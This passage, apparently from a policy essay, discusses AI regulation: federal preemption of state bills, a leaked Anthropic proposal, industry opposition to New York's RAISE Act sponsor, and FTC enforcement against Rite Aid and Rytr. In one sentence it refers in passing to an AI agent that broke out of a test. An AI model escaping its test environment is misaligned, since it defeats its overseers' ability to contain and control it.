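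More plausibly, the companies get rules that require little of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A federal override would then protect large developers from stricter state rules. The leaked Anthropic bill is the best evidence for this suspicion, since a company was proposing both its own duties and the limits on what states could add. Amodei's November outline partly counters the suspicion, because it would let states exceed the federal standard in most areas.

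However, the industry has not acted as though it wanted frontier rules as a distraction. Anthropic supported SB 53, but in 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a political group to fight state AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. A company that saw frontier laws as a harmless diversion would have had no reason to campaign against the sponsor of one.

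Karpf's most useful point comes from Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025. Khan argues that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products do. Its ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to chatbots, hiring tools and nudify sites, whatever the size of the model. In December 2023, while Khan was chair, the commission used existing law to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

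The commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and it acts only after people have been hurt. Its powers would have been little use against an agent that broke out of a test. But existing law already covers many of the harms in the incident records and is under-enforced. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, cancelled an order that Khan's commission had imposed on Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could produce fake customer reviews. One reason it gave was the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. Someone worried about neglected present harms would do better to contest decisions like that one than to oppose a safety framework for OpenAI.
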